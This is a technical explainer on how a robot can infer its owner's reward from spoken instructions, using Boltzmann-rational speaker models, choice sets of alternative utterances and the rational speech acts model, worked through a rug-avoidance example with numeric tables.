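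The inequalities alone don't determine how to handle ties. The owner with (2, 0) values "avoid the rug" and "stay" equally, at zero. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) derive the exact limit in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. The probability of every reward for which λ* is not among the best instructions drops to zero, and each other reward keeps its prior probability divided by the number of instructions tied for best. This owner's reward therefore keeps half as much of its prior probability as the first owner's.

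| β | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.297 | 0.348 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.190 | 0.363 |
| 10 | 0.661 | 0.004 | 0.335 |
| ∞ | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 |

Suppose the owner's true reward is (0, 1) and "avoid the rug" was a slip. After that one sentence, a robot that assumes β = 10 gives the true reward almost no probability, while a robot that assumes β = 0.5 has barely changed its belief. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring toward a low β. They prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes.

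*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes another safeguard, which is to assume that people follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise. With β = 10, this would give the true owner a probability of 0.027, about six times as high as before.

The derivation from satisficing ties β to the average shortfall for one reward at a time, so it doesn't justify using one β for all three owners. In the rug example, β = 2 corresponds to an average shortfall of about 0.21 for the first two owners but only 0.06 for the third, who has two equally good instructions to choose from. A robot that assumed the same average shortfall for every owner couldn't use the same β for all three. A shared β is a convenient assumption that would have to be tested against the words people actually choose.

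### Only the averages matter

With a linear reward r(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ), the weights come out of the expectation, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note for written rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda)}[r(\xi)] = \theta \cdot \bar\Phi(\lambda), \qquad \bar\Phi(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda)}[\Phi(\xi)]$$

The vector Φ̄(λ) holds the mean features of the instruction. "Avoid the rug" has a mean of 0 for crossing the rug and 1/2 for reaching the goal, while "go to the goal" has 1/2 and 1. Everything else about the grounding, including how many trajectories it covers and how they differ, drops out. The odds between any two instructions depend only on the difference in their means:

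$$\frac{P(\lambda_1 \mid \theta, \Lambda)}{P(\lambda_2 \mid \theta, \Lambda)} = \exp\left(\beta\, \theta \cdot [\bar\Phi(\lambda_1) - \bar\Phi(\lambda_2)]\right)$$

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* arrives at a similar average without hand-picked features.

That 2025 paper represents what a person expects a machine to do as a probability distribution over trajectories, and reduces that distribution to how often, on average, each transition from one state to another occurs.

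In the limit of large β, each rejected instruction λ restricts the true weights θ to one side of a plane through the origin, where θ·[Φ̄(λ*) − Φ̄(λ)] ≥ 0 and λ* is the chosen instruction. With only two weights, a and b, the planes are lines, and a ≥ b ≥ 0 is the wedge between two of them, which covers one eighth of all directions. A choice from n instructions gives up to n − 1 such constraints, while a comparison between two trajectories gives one.

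Two instructions with the same mean features are equally probable whatever the owner wants. Suppose the only feature is the robot's position across a corridor, from 0 at the left wall to 1 at the right. "Keep to the middle" has a mean of 0.5, and so does "keep to a wall" if the robot is equally likely to choose either wall. The owner may strongly prefer one, but the robot can't learn which from either instruction until someone adds a feature such as distance to the nearest wall.

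For the same reason, the spread of outcomes doesn't affect the value. A shortcut that is equally likely to make the robot two or ten minutes late has the same value as a main road that always makes it six minutes late. If the owner has a train to catch in eight minutes, a feature for missing the train would distinguish the two routes. An owner who dislikes gambling on how the robot will interpret a sentence is harder to represent, because the formula always averages over interpretations.

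*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) gives the exact condition under which two sets of weights predict the same pairwise choices, and it carries over to instructions. With the same β, θ and θ′ predict the same choices exactly when (θ − θ′)·[Φ̄(λ₁) − Φ̄(λ₂)] = 0 for every pair of instructions. If all of the owner's possible instructions lead to equally noisy behaviour on average, the robot will never learn from them whether the owner minds noise.

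*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if another environment lets trajectories differ in ways the first does not. In the paper's simulated lava world, randomly drawn pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, and many comparisons therefore taught the learner nothing about lava.

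Instructions, like other Boltzmann-rational choices, also determine only the product of β and the weights, not the scale of the weights themselves. If the robot mistakes an owner with weights (4, 2) and β = 1 for one with weights (2, 1) and β = 2, it will think the rug is worth only half as long a detour as the owner would like. *The Missing Coefficients* removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. This fixes a unit but doesn't determine how many minutes that unit is worth.

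Ghosal and colleagues instead estimate β in a calibration round, in which they tell people what reward to pursue and measure how reliably people pursue it. In a study with seven people, using the fitted β improved what the system learned from demonstrations, which were hard to give because the controls were slippery. It did not worsen what the system learned from comparisons, which were easy. The study did not test language, and there is no reason to expect people to be as reliable with words as with demonstrations or comparisons.

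Designers may also be tempted to use the mean features to avoid computing the denominator, which requires the expected reward of every instruction the owner could have given, and that list may be very long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the same problem with written rewards. In one of their approximations, the robot acts as if it had seen β demonstrations with the given mean features. Applied to "avoid the rug", this gives 0.364, 0.147 and 0.490. The most probable owner is now the one who doesn't care about the goal, because demonstrations that reach the goal only half the time suggest such an owner. The answer changes here because the shortcut compares the instruction with trajectories instead of with other instructions.

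*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) also reduces a command to features. Its teachers' commands referred to clusters of objects, so the system detected which corner a command mentioned and combined the features of the actions available there. It then used the result to update a bell-shaped belief about the weights.

### Choosing a trajectory first and words second

So far the speaker has compared instructions by what the robot might do with them. A speaker could also decide on a trajectory first and then look for words that describe it. The probability of an instruction is then a sum over the trajectories the speaker might have had in mind:

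$$P(\lambda \mid r, \Lambda) = \sum_{\xi} P(\lambda \mid \xi)\, \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi'))}$$

Lin and colleagues use this link in their flight-booking model. Suppose also that the speaker says only true things and prefers specific ones, choosing each instruction λ that covers ξ with probability proportional to 1/|G(λ)|. A speaker who wants the robot to stay says "stay" two thirds of the time and "avoid the rug" one third of the time. A speaker who wants it to go round the rug says "avoid the rug" and "go to the goal" equally often, and one who wants it to go across can only say "go to the goal".

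Take the owner with (2, 1) and β = 2. The trajectories stay, across and round have probabilities 0.117, 0.016 and 0.867. The owner therefore says "avoid the rug" with probability 0.117/3 + 0.867/2, or about 0.473. The other two owners say it with probabilities 0.255 and 0.413. The resulting beliefs are close to the earlier ones when β = 2, but not when β is large:

| Speaker | β | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
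|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares instructions | 2 | 0.447 | 0.190 | 0.363 |
| Chooses a trajectory first | 2 | 0.414 | 0.224 | 0.362 |
| Compares instructions | ∞ | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Chooses a trajectory first | ∞ | 0.429 | 0.214 | 0.357 |

The first link averages the rewards and then takes the exponential, while the second takes the exponential of each reward and then adds. Jeon and colleagues notice the same difference between their own formula and an earlier method for inferring preferences from the state of a room, and remark that the two would agree only if the exponential were a straight line. For a modest spread of rewards, the average of the exponentials is larger than the exponential of the average by a factor of about

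$$\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\, \mathrm{Var}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda)}[r(\xi)]\right)$$

so the gap grows with β and with how much the trajectories under one instruction differ in reward.

The difference between the two kinds of speaker can be very large. Suppose an owner hates wheels on the rug, with a = 10 and b = 1. A speaker who compares instructions sees an even chance that "go to the goal" will send the robot over the rug, and says it about once in 11,000 times. A speaker who chooses a trajectory first almost always has the route around the rug in mind, which "go to the goal" describes well, and says it 44% of the time. A robot that assumes the first kind of speaker will conclude from "go to the goal" that the owner doesn't much mind wheels on the rug. If the owner took it for granted that the robot would go around, that conclusion is wrong, and the robot may drive over the rug as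 a result.

Noise in the choice of words also limits what we can learn from the second link. Even a speaker who always picks the best trajectory may describe it in several ways, so the owner who doesn't care about the rug keeps a probability of 0.214 however large β is. Since every owner with positive a and b prefers the route round, a perfectly rational speaker's "avoid the rug" gives no information about whether a is larger than b.

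If each instruction described exactly one trajectory and each trajectory had exactly one instruction, the two links would be identical. Otherwise, which link fits better depends on the situation. A traveller looking at a short list of flights has probably picked one before speaking. An owner who sets a rule for the living room may have no particular path in mind, so comparing instructions makes more sense in that case. Jeon and colleagues test their framework only in simulations that don't involve language, so they offer no evidence that speakers follow the first link.

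### Combining several pieces of evidence

If the owner's choices are independent of one another once the reward is given, their likelihoods multiply:

$$P(r \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto P(r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)$$

Here each cᵢ is an instruction or any other kind of feedback, and 𝒞ᵢ is the set it came from. Each factor can have its own β and grounding. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) writes six kinds of feedback in this form, including ratings and corrections. A factor can also bear on θ without going through trajectories. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a language model infers which features an utterance concerns and how their weights should change, and the system treats its output as evidence about the change in θ.

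One kind of evidence can provide information that another lacks. After "avoid the rug", the robot is unsure whether the owner cares about the goal. Asking the owner to compare the routes across and round would not change the odds between (2, 1) and (2, 0), because the rewards of those routes differ only by a. If the owner instead compares going round with staying and prefers going round, again with β = 2, the probabilities become 0.530, 0.225 and 0.245.

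Jeon and colleagues propose that the robot ask for whichever kind of feedback it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. In their simulations, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that the order depends on β, with comparisons more informative than demonstrations when people make many mistakes. A reviewer of Jeon and colleagues' paper objected that their rule ignores how much effort each kind of feedback takes. This matters especially for language, since speaking often takes the least effort.

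Multiplying likelihoods is risky when the choices are not independent. If the owner says "avoid the rug" ten times, the formula raises the probability of (2, 1) from 0.447 to 0.888. That would be reasonable if the owner had weighed the options afresh each time, but people also repeat themselves because they think nobody heard. Lin and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in their flight-booking data. Speakers often mentioned the same prominent preferences from round to round, so later sentences added less information than earlier ones, while the flights being described kept providing new information.

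A pair of instructions that belong together can cause a worse mistake. Suppose the owner says "avoid the rug" and then "go to the goal". A person would normally take this to mean that the robot should go round the rug to the goal. Multiplying the likelihoods gives probabilities of 0.388, 0.518 and 0.094, so the robot thinks the owner most likely doesn't care about the rug. It has treated "go to the goal" as a separate choice and counted the owner's not saying "avoid the rug" as evidence, even though the owner had just said it. If the robot instead treats the pair as one instruction that covers only the route round the rug, and adds that instruction to the choice set, the probabilities are 0.459, 0.301 and 0.240.

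Independence also fails when the owner can choose how to give feedback. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path also gives evidence by choosing not to correct it. Jeon and colleagues model this as two choices, first the kind of feedback and then the feedback itself, and give the first choice its own rationality coefficient, β₀. In one of their simulated maps, every available correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was sensible. A robot that accounted for the choice between kinds of feedback became more confident that lava was bad. In another map, the person corrected the robot when they could have switched it off, which showed that reaching the goal mattered.

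The extra inference helps only if people do choose between kinds of feedback in this way. An owner who shouts "stop" may have done so only because their hands were full. When a simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate formed badly distorted beliefs and chose worse behaviour. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption for people who seem to choose poorly between kinds of feedback.

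## The instructions the speaker could have given instead

The probabilities in the rug example depend on a list of three instructions, "avoid the rug", "go to the goal" and "stay", which the owner never saw. Jeon and colleagues define the choice set Λ as the instructions "considered in-domain", so the designer has to decide which instructions those are. Some guesswork is unavoidable because the designer can't ask an owner to choose from every possible sentence. But the denominator of the likelihood sums over all of Λ, so two robots with different lists will draw different conclusions from the same words.

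### Changing the list

Suppose the robot still hears "avoid the rug" and assumes β = 2, but its designer either removes "stay" from the list or keeps it and adds "go round the rug to the goal". The added instruction covers one trajectory and is worth b.

| Choice set | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 0.447 | 0.190 | 0.363 |
| Without "stay" | 0.389 | 0.143 | 0.468 |
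| With "go round the rug to the goal" | 0.325 | 0.213 | 0.462 |

Both changes make the owner who doesn't care about the goal, (2, 0), the most probable. Without "stay", that owner has no other good option and says "avoid the rug" 88% of the time instead of 47%. With the longer instruction on the list, the owner who minds the rug and wants the robot at the goal usually chooses it, and says "avoid the rug" only 22% of the time instead of 58%. That owner's probability is then slightly below the one third it had before the instruction.

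The effect is strongest when the speaker is perfectly rational. Such a speaker would choose "avoid the rug" over the longer instruction only if b/2 ≥ b, and over "stay" only if b/2 ≥ 0. From these two conditions, the robot infers that b = 0, so it stays where it is if the trip drains its battery at all.

### Why vague instructions look irrational

The trouble is general. Let m be the highest reward that any trajectory gets under the reward r. The expected reward of an instruction is an average, so

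$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda)}[r(\xi)] \le m \quad \text{for every } \lambda \in \Lambda$$

with equality only if ψ(λ) puts all its probability on trajectories worth m. An instruction that names only the best trajectories is worth exactly m, so if speech is free, no other instruction can beat it. A perfectly rational speaker who has such an instruction available will say something vaguer only if everything the vaguer words might lead to is equally good. If Λ contains a precise instruction for every trajectory, the robot must take any vague instruction to mean that the owner is indifferent among all the behaviours it permits.

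Noise weakens this conclusion, but it still holds. The owner with (2, 1) and β = 2 would say "avoid the rug" only 0.37 times as often as "go round the rug to the goal". If Λ contained only one precise instruction for each trajectory, giving an instruction would be equivalent to giving a demonstration.

This is closely related to what linguists call the *symmetry problem*, which *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (Hu, Levy and colleagues, 2023) discusses. Someone who hears "some of the students passed" usually infers that not all of them did, because the speaker could have said "all". But the speaker could also have said "some but not all", and by the same reasoning the listener should infer that this is false too, which contradicts the first inference. In the rug example, "avoid the rug" covers two trajectories, and "stay" and "go round the rug to the goal"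 each describe one of them. Rejecting "stay" suggests that the goal is worth something and rejecting the other suggests that it isn't, so b = 0 is the only value left.

### Putting a price on words

People leave things out partly because talking takes effort. If |λ| is the number of words in an instruction and κ the price of a word in units of reward, the speaker's choice becomes

$$P(\lambda \mid r, \Lambda) \propto \exp\left(\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda)}[r(\xi)] - \kappa|\lambda|\right)\right)$$

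"Stay" has one word, "avoid the rug" three, "go to the goal" four and "go round the rug to the goal" seven. With all four on the list and β = 2, the beliefs are:

| Price per word | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.325 | 0.213 | 0.462 |
| 0.1 | 0.382 | 0.235 | 0.384 |
| 0.2 | 0.422 | 0.264 | 0.314 |

The per-word penalty can explain why the owner didn't use seven words. It also gives "stay" the smallest penalty of any option, so the owner's not choosing it becomes stronger evidence that the owner wants the robot at the goal. For a perfectly rational speaker, the inequalities are now 4κ ≤ b ≤ 8κ and a ≥ b − 2κ. With a penalty of κ = 0.2 per word, b must lie between 0.8 and 1.6, and only the owner with (2, 1) satisfies both inequalities.

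Knowing the penalty a speaker puts on each word would even fix the unit of reward, which choices alone can't determine. But few designers will know it, and it is surely larger when people type on a phone than when they talk. A penalty of 0.1 per word would require b to lie between 0.4 and 0.8, which rules out all three owners.

Adding a cost for each utterance doesn't settle which alternative instructions belong on the list either. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) models speakers who choose among equally effective utterances by cost alone, but what it means to minimise cost still depends on the set of alternatives. If that set ignores the speaker's goal, minimising cost reflects what the speaker thinks a listener expects to hear.

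### What comes to mind

Perhaps the owner simply didn't think of the longer sentence. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), a guide to a family of models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other, suggests giving each utterance a *salience* S(λ), the ease with which it comes to mind:

$$P(\lambda \mid r, \Lambda) \propto S(\lambda)\, \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda)}[r(\xi)]\right)$$

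Unlike the cost, salience is outside the exponential, because a more rational speaker shouldn't be more inclined to pick whatever comes to mind first. If the seven-word instruction is a tenth as salient as the others, the beliefs at β = 2 are 0.424, 0.195 and 0.381. As β grows, though, the speaker ends up choosing the best instruction even if it is only faintly salient, and the robot returns to b = 0.

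Uncertainty about the set itself holds up better. The robot can average the likelihood over the lists that the owner might have had in mind:

$$P(\lambda^* \mid r) = \sum_{\Lambda} P(\Lambda)\, P(\lambda^* \mid r, \Lambda)$$

Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that "go round the rug to the goal" never occurred to the owner. For a perfectly rational speaker, the robot's beliefs are now 0.545, 0 and 0.455, so the owner who minds the rug and wants the robot at the goal is again the most probable. The robot also becomes 82% sure that the owner didn't think of the longer sentence.

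Human listeners may do something similar. In one study that Hu and colleagues draw on, everyone who heard "sometimes" inferred "not always", but only 4% of those who heard "ugly" inferred "not hideous". Hu and colleagues used language models to estimate how much a listener would expect the stronger word as an alternative, and compared the estimates with human judgements on 148 such pairs and on 1,363 sentences containing "some". People drew the inference more often when the alternative was more expected. Across the word pairs, this result was robust only when Hu and colleagues treated alternatives as meanings, by pooling words that express similar concepts.

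If a designer lists "stay" in ten different wordings, the robot's beliefs in the original example shift from 0.447, 0.190 and 0.363 to 0.468, 0.319 and 0.212, because each wording counts as a separate option that the owner turned down. Pooling instructions with the same grounding into a single option avoids this, provided that the owner's choice between wordings doesn't depend on the reward.

### When the robot has the wrong list

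Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

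Their experiments use demonstrations, which need no grounding. In four simulated grids containing lava and a goal, a simulated person picked the best demonstration from one set, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from another. The sets were random subsets of the demonstrations that would be optimal under some reward. Freedman and colleagues measured *regret*, the true reward the robot loses by planning with the wrong set instead of the right one. They sorted the errors by how the sets overlap and by whether the best option in either set was open to the person:

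| Class | Robot's set | Best option open to the person? | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Yes | 0.04 | – |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | −0.04 | – |
| A3 | Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| B2 | Too large | No | 0.228 | 1.64 |
| B3 | Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 | 24.73 |

If the person's best available option were missing from the robot's set, the robot would observe a choice that its model rules out. Freedman and colleagues say it should then fall back on a safe default. Median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The robot tended to be overconfident when its set was too small and underconfident when it was too large.

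The robot went wrong when it didn't know that the person had poor options. In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst of the options the robot assumed they had. One simulated person had only two routes available, both bad, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava were also available, so it inferred that the person liked lava and long trips.

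Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from the true set as from the assumed one, and if any two sets are equally likely to occur with those roles swapped. Swapping the sets turns a loss into an equal gain, so the two cancel. This explains why sets that are too small and sets that are too large give mirror-image results, but designers can't rely on it because nothing makes their mistakes symmetrical.

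In a more realistic test, the person had a bias and considered only demonstrations that end at the goal, but the robot assumed they had also considered stopping elsewhere. Its regret was 0.666. An owner who assumes the robot will finish its errand has the same bias, and never considers saying "stay".

Freedman and colleagues advise designers to err toward a large choice set. For language, following that advice alone is risky because a longer, more precise sentence nearly always exists, so a large set will keep including better instructions that the speaker never considered. Adding "go round the rug to the goal" when the owner didn't think of it is an error of this kind (class B2 in the table). A large set of sentences therefore also needs a measure of how much effort each one takes to say or how easily it comes to mind.

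### Learning from the remarks a person passed over

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, by Yang, Jun and colleagues, gets a training signal from the remarks a person could have made but didn't. The person watches one robot trajectory and makes a comparative remark, such as "move farther from the stove". They could have commented on the robot's speed or height instead, so moving farther from the stove would probably improve the trajectory most.

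The system first learns what such remarks mean. It trains on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first, whether or not anyone would prefer it. From these it learns features Φ(ξ) for each trajectory and a direction u(λ) for each remark, so that adding the direction to a trajectory's features gives those of an imagined, improved trajectory. If σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and r scores a list of features, the loss for one remark λ about a trajectory ξ has two terms:

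$$L_{\text{explicit}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\Phi(\xi) + u(\lambda)) - r(\Phi(\xi))\big)$$

$$L_{\text{implicit}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \sigma\big(r(\Phi(\xi) + u(\lambda)) - r(\Phi(\xi) + u(\lambda_j))\big)$$

The explicit term rewards the model for ranking the improved trajectory above the original. The implicit term rewards it for ranking the requested improvement above those that k other remarks, λ₁ to λₖ, would have led to. The system samples these remarks from a collection of sentences gathered in advance, so the set of remarks the speaker chose from is still a guess.

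This replaces the full denominator with a series of two-way Boltzmann choices. It also largely avoids the vagueness problem, because training pushes every u(λ) toward a length of one, so a remark can't score higher than the others just because its u(λ) is longer.

In separate simulations of an arm lifting a cube and an arm pressing a button, the learned direction agreed with the actual difference between unseen pairs of trajectories 84.9% and 82.9% of the time, respectively. Leaving the pretrained language model unadjusted lowered these figures to 76.3% and 73.4%. The system then learned simulated people's rewards in fewer rounds than a system that asked them to compare two trajectories.

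Using both loss terms worked better than using either alone. Hirota, Yang and colleagues repeated this test in a longer version of the work, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (2025), with an adjustable weight on the implicit term, and again found the combination best. This is the most direct evidence that the remarks people don't make are useful, but it comes from simulated people who were programmed to comment most often on the feature with the most to gain. The implicit term assumes much the same thing, so the test favours it, whereas real people may mention whatever they noticed last.

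Yang and colleagues ran a user study in which ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 remarks and made 20 comparisons. On average, they rated the language system 23.9% higher, and each remark took 11.3% less time than a comparison, including typing. Some of the time saved presumably came from watching one trajectory per question instead of two. Nine people found language time-efficient and one found comparisons time-efficient, but more people called comparisons convenient (eight, compared with six for language). The study tested the language system as a whole and did not test the implicit term separately.

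Hirota and colleagues also let the robot choose which trajectory to show next. It picks the one for which it expects the person's remark to be most informative about the reward. To predict that remark, the robot again needs a choice set, which here consists of directions in the learned feature space. The robot samples these directions according to its current belief, and the probability of a remark depends on how well it points from the trajectory shown toward the person's ideal one. In another study with ten people, choosing trajectories this way raised subjective scores by 8.31% compared with showing them at random.

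### Asking a language model for the alternatives

A fixed list of sentences, like this one or the one in Lin and colleagues' flight-booking study, suits one task. For open-ended speech, a language model can generate other things the speaker might have said. *(RSA)²* (2025), a model of figurative language, cuts a story off just as a character starts to speak and has a language model finish the line 50 times. It also uses the language model's probability for each line to estimate how likely people are to say it.

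The same trick would suit a robot. If it draws sentences λ₁ to λₙ from a language model in proportion to their salience, it can estimate the weighted denominator by a simple average:

$$\sum_{\lambda} S(\lambda)\, e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda)}[r(\xi)]} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda_j)}[r(\xi)]}$$

The salience of the sentence the owner actually said is the same for every candidate reward, so it cancels when the robot applies Bayes' rule. Repeated sentences should stay in the sample, since their frequency reflects their salience. The prompt should describe the room and the errand without hinting at what the owner wants, or the robot will count that hint as evidence.

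Language models seem fairly good at proposing such alternatives. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, built systems in which one component proposes alternatives, another evaluates them and fixed rules choose among them. One of these systems describes an object so that a listener can pick it out from a group. It proposes descriptions, checks which objects each one fits, and adds detail for up to five rounds until a description fits only the target. Across three tasks, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the language models reliably proposed suitable alternatives. As evaluators, the models did better at intuitive judgements than at formal or theoretical ones. A robot using this design would therefore have more reason to trust the list of instructions than the model's judgement of which trajectories comply with each.

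In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), language models chose their words by simulating how a listener would interpret each option, and the best models from several families communicated more accurately with 32 options than with 10. *PragReST* (2026) trains a language model to consider alternatives without being prompted. It first prompts a model to weigh what someone said against what they could plausibly have said instead, then trains the model on the resulting reasoning with the prompt removed. A version trained without the instruction to compare also improved on the original model, so at least some of the benefit comes from practice with this kind of problem.

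These four projects study what people mean, but none infers a reward for robot behaviour. *QuickLAP* does, and it doesn't need a list of alternative instructions because its language model estimates the change in reward weights directly from the words.

### Choosing to speak at all

Before choosing their words, the owner chose to speak, when they could have pushed the robot aside, switched it off or let it carry on. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback, with its separate coefficient β₀, the *meta-choice*. If 𝒞ᵢ is the set of options within one kind of feedback, and ψ₀(𝒞ᵢ) is the distribution over trajectories that the person would bring about by using it, then

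$$P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r) \propto \exp\left(\beta_0\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi_0(\mathcal{C}_i)}[r(\xi)]\right)$$

Suppose the robot is already on its way across the rug, and the owner can either let it continue or give one of the original three instructions. With β = β₀ = 2, an owner who minds the rug and wants the robot at the goal gives an instruction 93% of the time. The owner who doesn't mind the rug does so only 40% of the time, since the robot is already doing what they want. When the robot hears "avoid the rug" and accounts for the interruption, the probability that the owner doesn't mind the rug falls to 0.089, compared with 0.190 from the words alone.

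Jeon and colleagues note that people may also weigh their own effort, especially when one kind of feedback is much harder to give than another. If speaking up reduces the owner's reward by half a unit, the same interruption lowers that probability to 0.049, because an owner with little to gain would have kept quiet.

The robot has to assume a value for β₀, but the value need not be precise unless people pick the kind of feedback at random. When Jeon and colleagues simulated people who chose between kinds of feedback with moderate reliability, robots that assumed too high or too low a β₀ reached nearly the same beliefs as robots given the true value.

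The owner's silence is also evidence. If the owner watches the robot roll across the rug and says nothing, the probability that they don't mind rises from one third to 0.87. This inference is valid only if the owner was watching and knew they could object. Without that condition, a robot that cleans while everyone is at work would raise its estimate every day that nobody minds, even though nobody had seen it clean.

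## Literal and pragmatic interpretation

A robot that hears "Do not go into the water" can comply by standing still. Jeon and colleagues use this example to show the limits of *literal interpretation*, in which the listener considers only what the words of an utterance mean. If every trajectory that stays dry is equally likely to be what the speaker wanted, standing still is as good a response as walking along the bank. Most human listeners would infer that the speaker wanted the robot to do something, because a speaker who wanted it to do nothing would have said so. In *pragmatic interpretation*, the listener draws this extra conclusion by considering why the speaker chose these words over others.

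The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of such inferences in 1975. Listeners assume that speakers are trying to be truthful, relevant and informative enough for the purpose at hand. If a driver says "I'm out of petrol" and a passer-by answers "there's a petrol station round the corner", the driver concludes that the station is open, since the answer would otherwise be useless. Grice called this kind of implied meaning an *implicature*. A speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction, so the passer-by could add "but it may be closed by now". Adding "but there isn't one" would contradict the literal meaning of the answer.

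The robot can use the formula for comparing instructions to infer what its owner wants. Suppose the only ways to stay dry are to stand still and to walk along the bank to the far side, and the owner could also have said "do nothing". One kind of owner assigns a value of 1 to having the robot on the far side, and another assigns −1. With β = 2, the first says "do not go into the water" 73% of the time and the second 27%. If the robot initially considered both kinds equally likely, after hearing this instruction it thinks there is a 73% chance that the owner wants it on the far side, so it walks there.

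The pragmatic interpretation of an instruction depends on the list of alternatives. In the rug example, "go to the goal" was also available, so hearing "avoid the rug" slightly lowered the probability that the owner wanted the robot at the goal.

### The rational speech acts model

Linguists and cognitive scientists often formalize Grice's account with the *rational speech acts* model. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) explains it with an example in which Alice says "I ate some of the cookies" and her listener, Bob, infers that she didn't eat them all.

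Suppose there were three cookies, Bob considers every number from zero to three equally likely, and Alice could have said "none", "some" or "all". Let w be the number she ate and λ what she said. The model starts with an imaginary *literal listener*, who rules out the states in which the words are false and otherwise keeps the prior:

$$L_0(w \mid \lambda) \propto \mathbb{1}[\lambda \text{ is true of } w]\, P(w)$$

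After hearing "some", this listener assigns a probability of 1/3 each to Alice having eaten one, two or three cookies. After hearing "all", the listener is certain that she ate three.

The *speaker* wants the literal listener to believe the truth, and chooses noisily among the available utterances:

$$S_1(\lambda \mid w) \propto \exp\left(\beta \ln L_0(w \mid \lambda)\right) = L_0(w \mid \lambda)^{\beta}$$

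Let β = 1. If Alice ate all three, a literal listener would assign the truth a probability of 1 after hearing "all" and 1/3 after hearing "some", so Alice says "some" a quarter of the time. If she ate one or two, she can truthfully say only "some".

Finally, the *pragmatic listener* works backwards from the speaker's choice with Bayes' rule:

$$L_1(w \mid \lambda) \propto S_1(\lambda \mid w)\, P(w)$$

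| Cookies eaten | Literal listener after "some" | Chance that the speaker says "some" | Pragmatic listener after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/9 |

The probability that Alice ate everything falls from 1/3 to 1/9, and with β = 3 it would fall below 2%. If she adds "in fact, all of them", the literal listener rules out one and two cookies, and the implicature disappears.

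### Whether the two models are equivalent

Jeon and colleagues write that their model of language "is in fact equivalent to the rational speech acts model". The two models have the same structure, but their speakers have different objectives. Both models treat the speaker as a noisy chooser and invert the choice with Bayes' rule, and Jeon and colleagues' grounding function ψ plays much the same role as the literal listener. The standard speaker maximises ln L₀(w | λ), the logarithm of the probability that a literal listener gives to the truth, while Jeon and colleagues' speaker maximises the expected reward of the behaviour that follows.

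The standard speaker never says anything false, however noisy its choice, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A reward-based speaker judges utterances by their expected reward, so it will prefer a false one if that leads to better behaviour.

Instructions are not true or false, but we can count one as true of a trajectory that complies with it. Take an owner who has in mind the route round the rug and can say "avoid the rug" (stay or go round), "go to the goal" (across or round) or "stay". A standard speaker looks only at how much probability each instruction gives to the route round. For the reward-based speaker, consider two sets of values. In one, going round is worth 1 and everything else 0. In the other, going round is worth 1, staying 0.9 and crossing the rug −10. With β = 2, the owner chooses each instruction with these probabilities:

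| Instruction | Standard speaker | Reward-based, only going round has value | Reward-based, crossing is terrible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid the rug" | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| "Go to the goal" | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| "Stay" | 0 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

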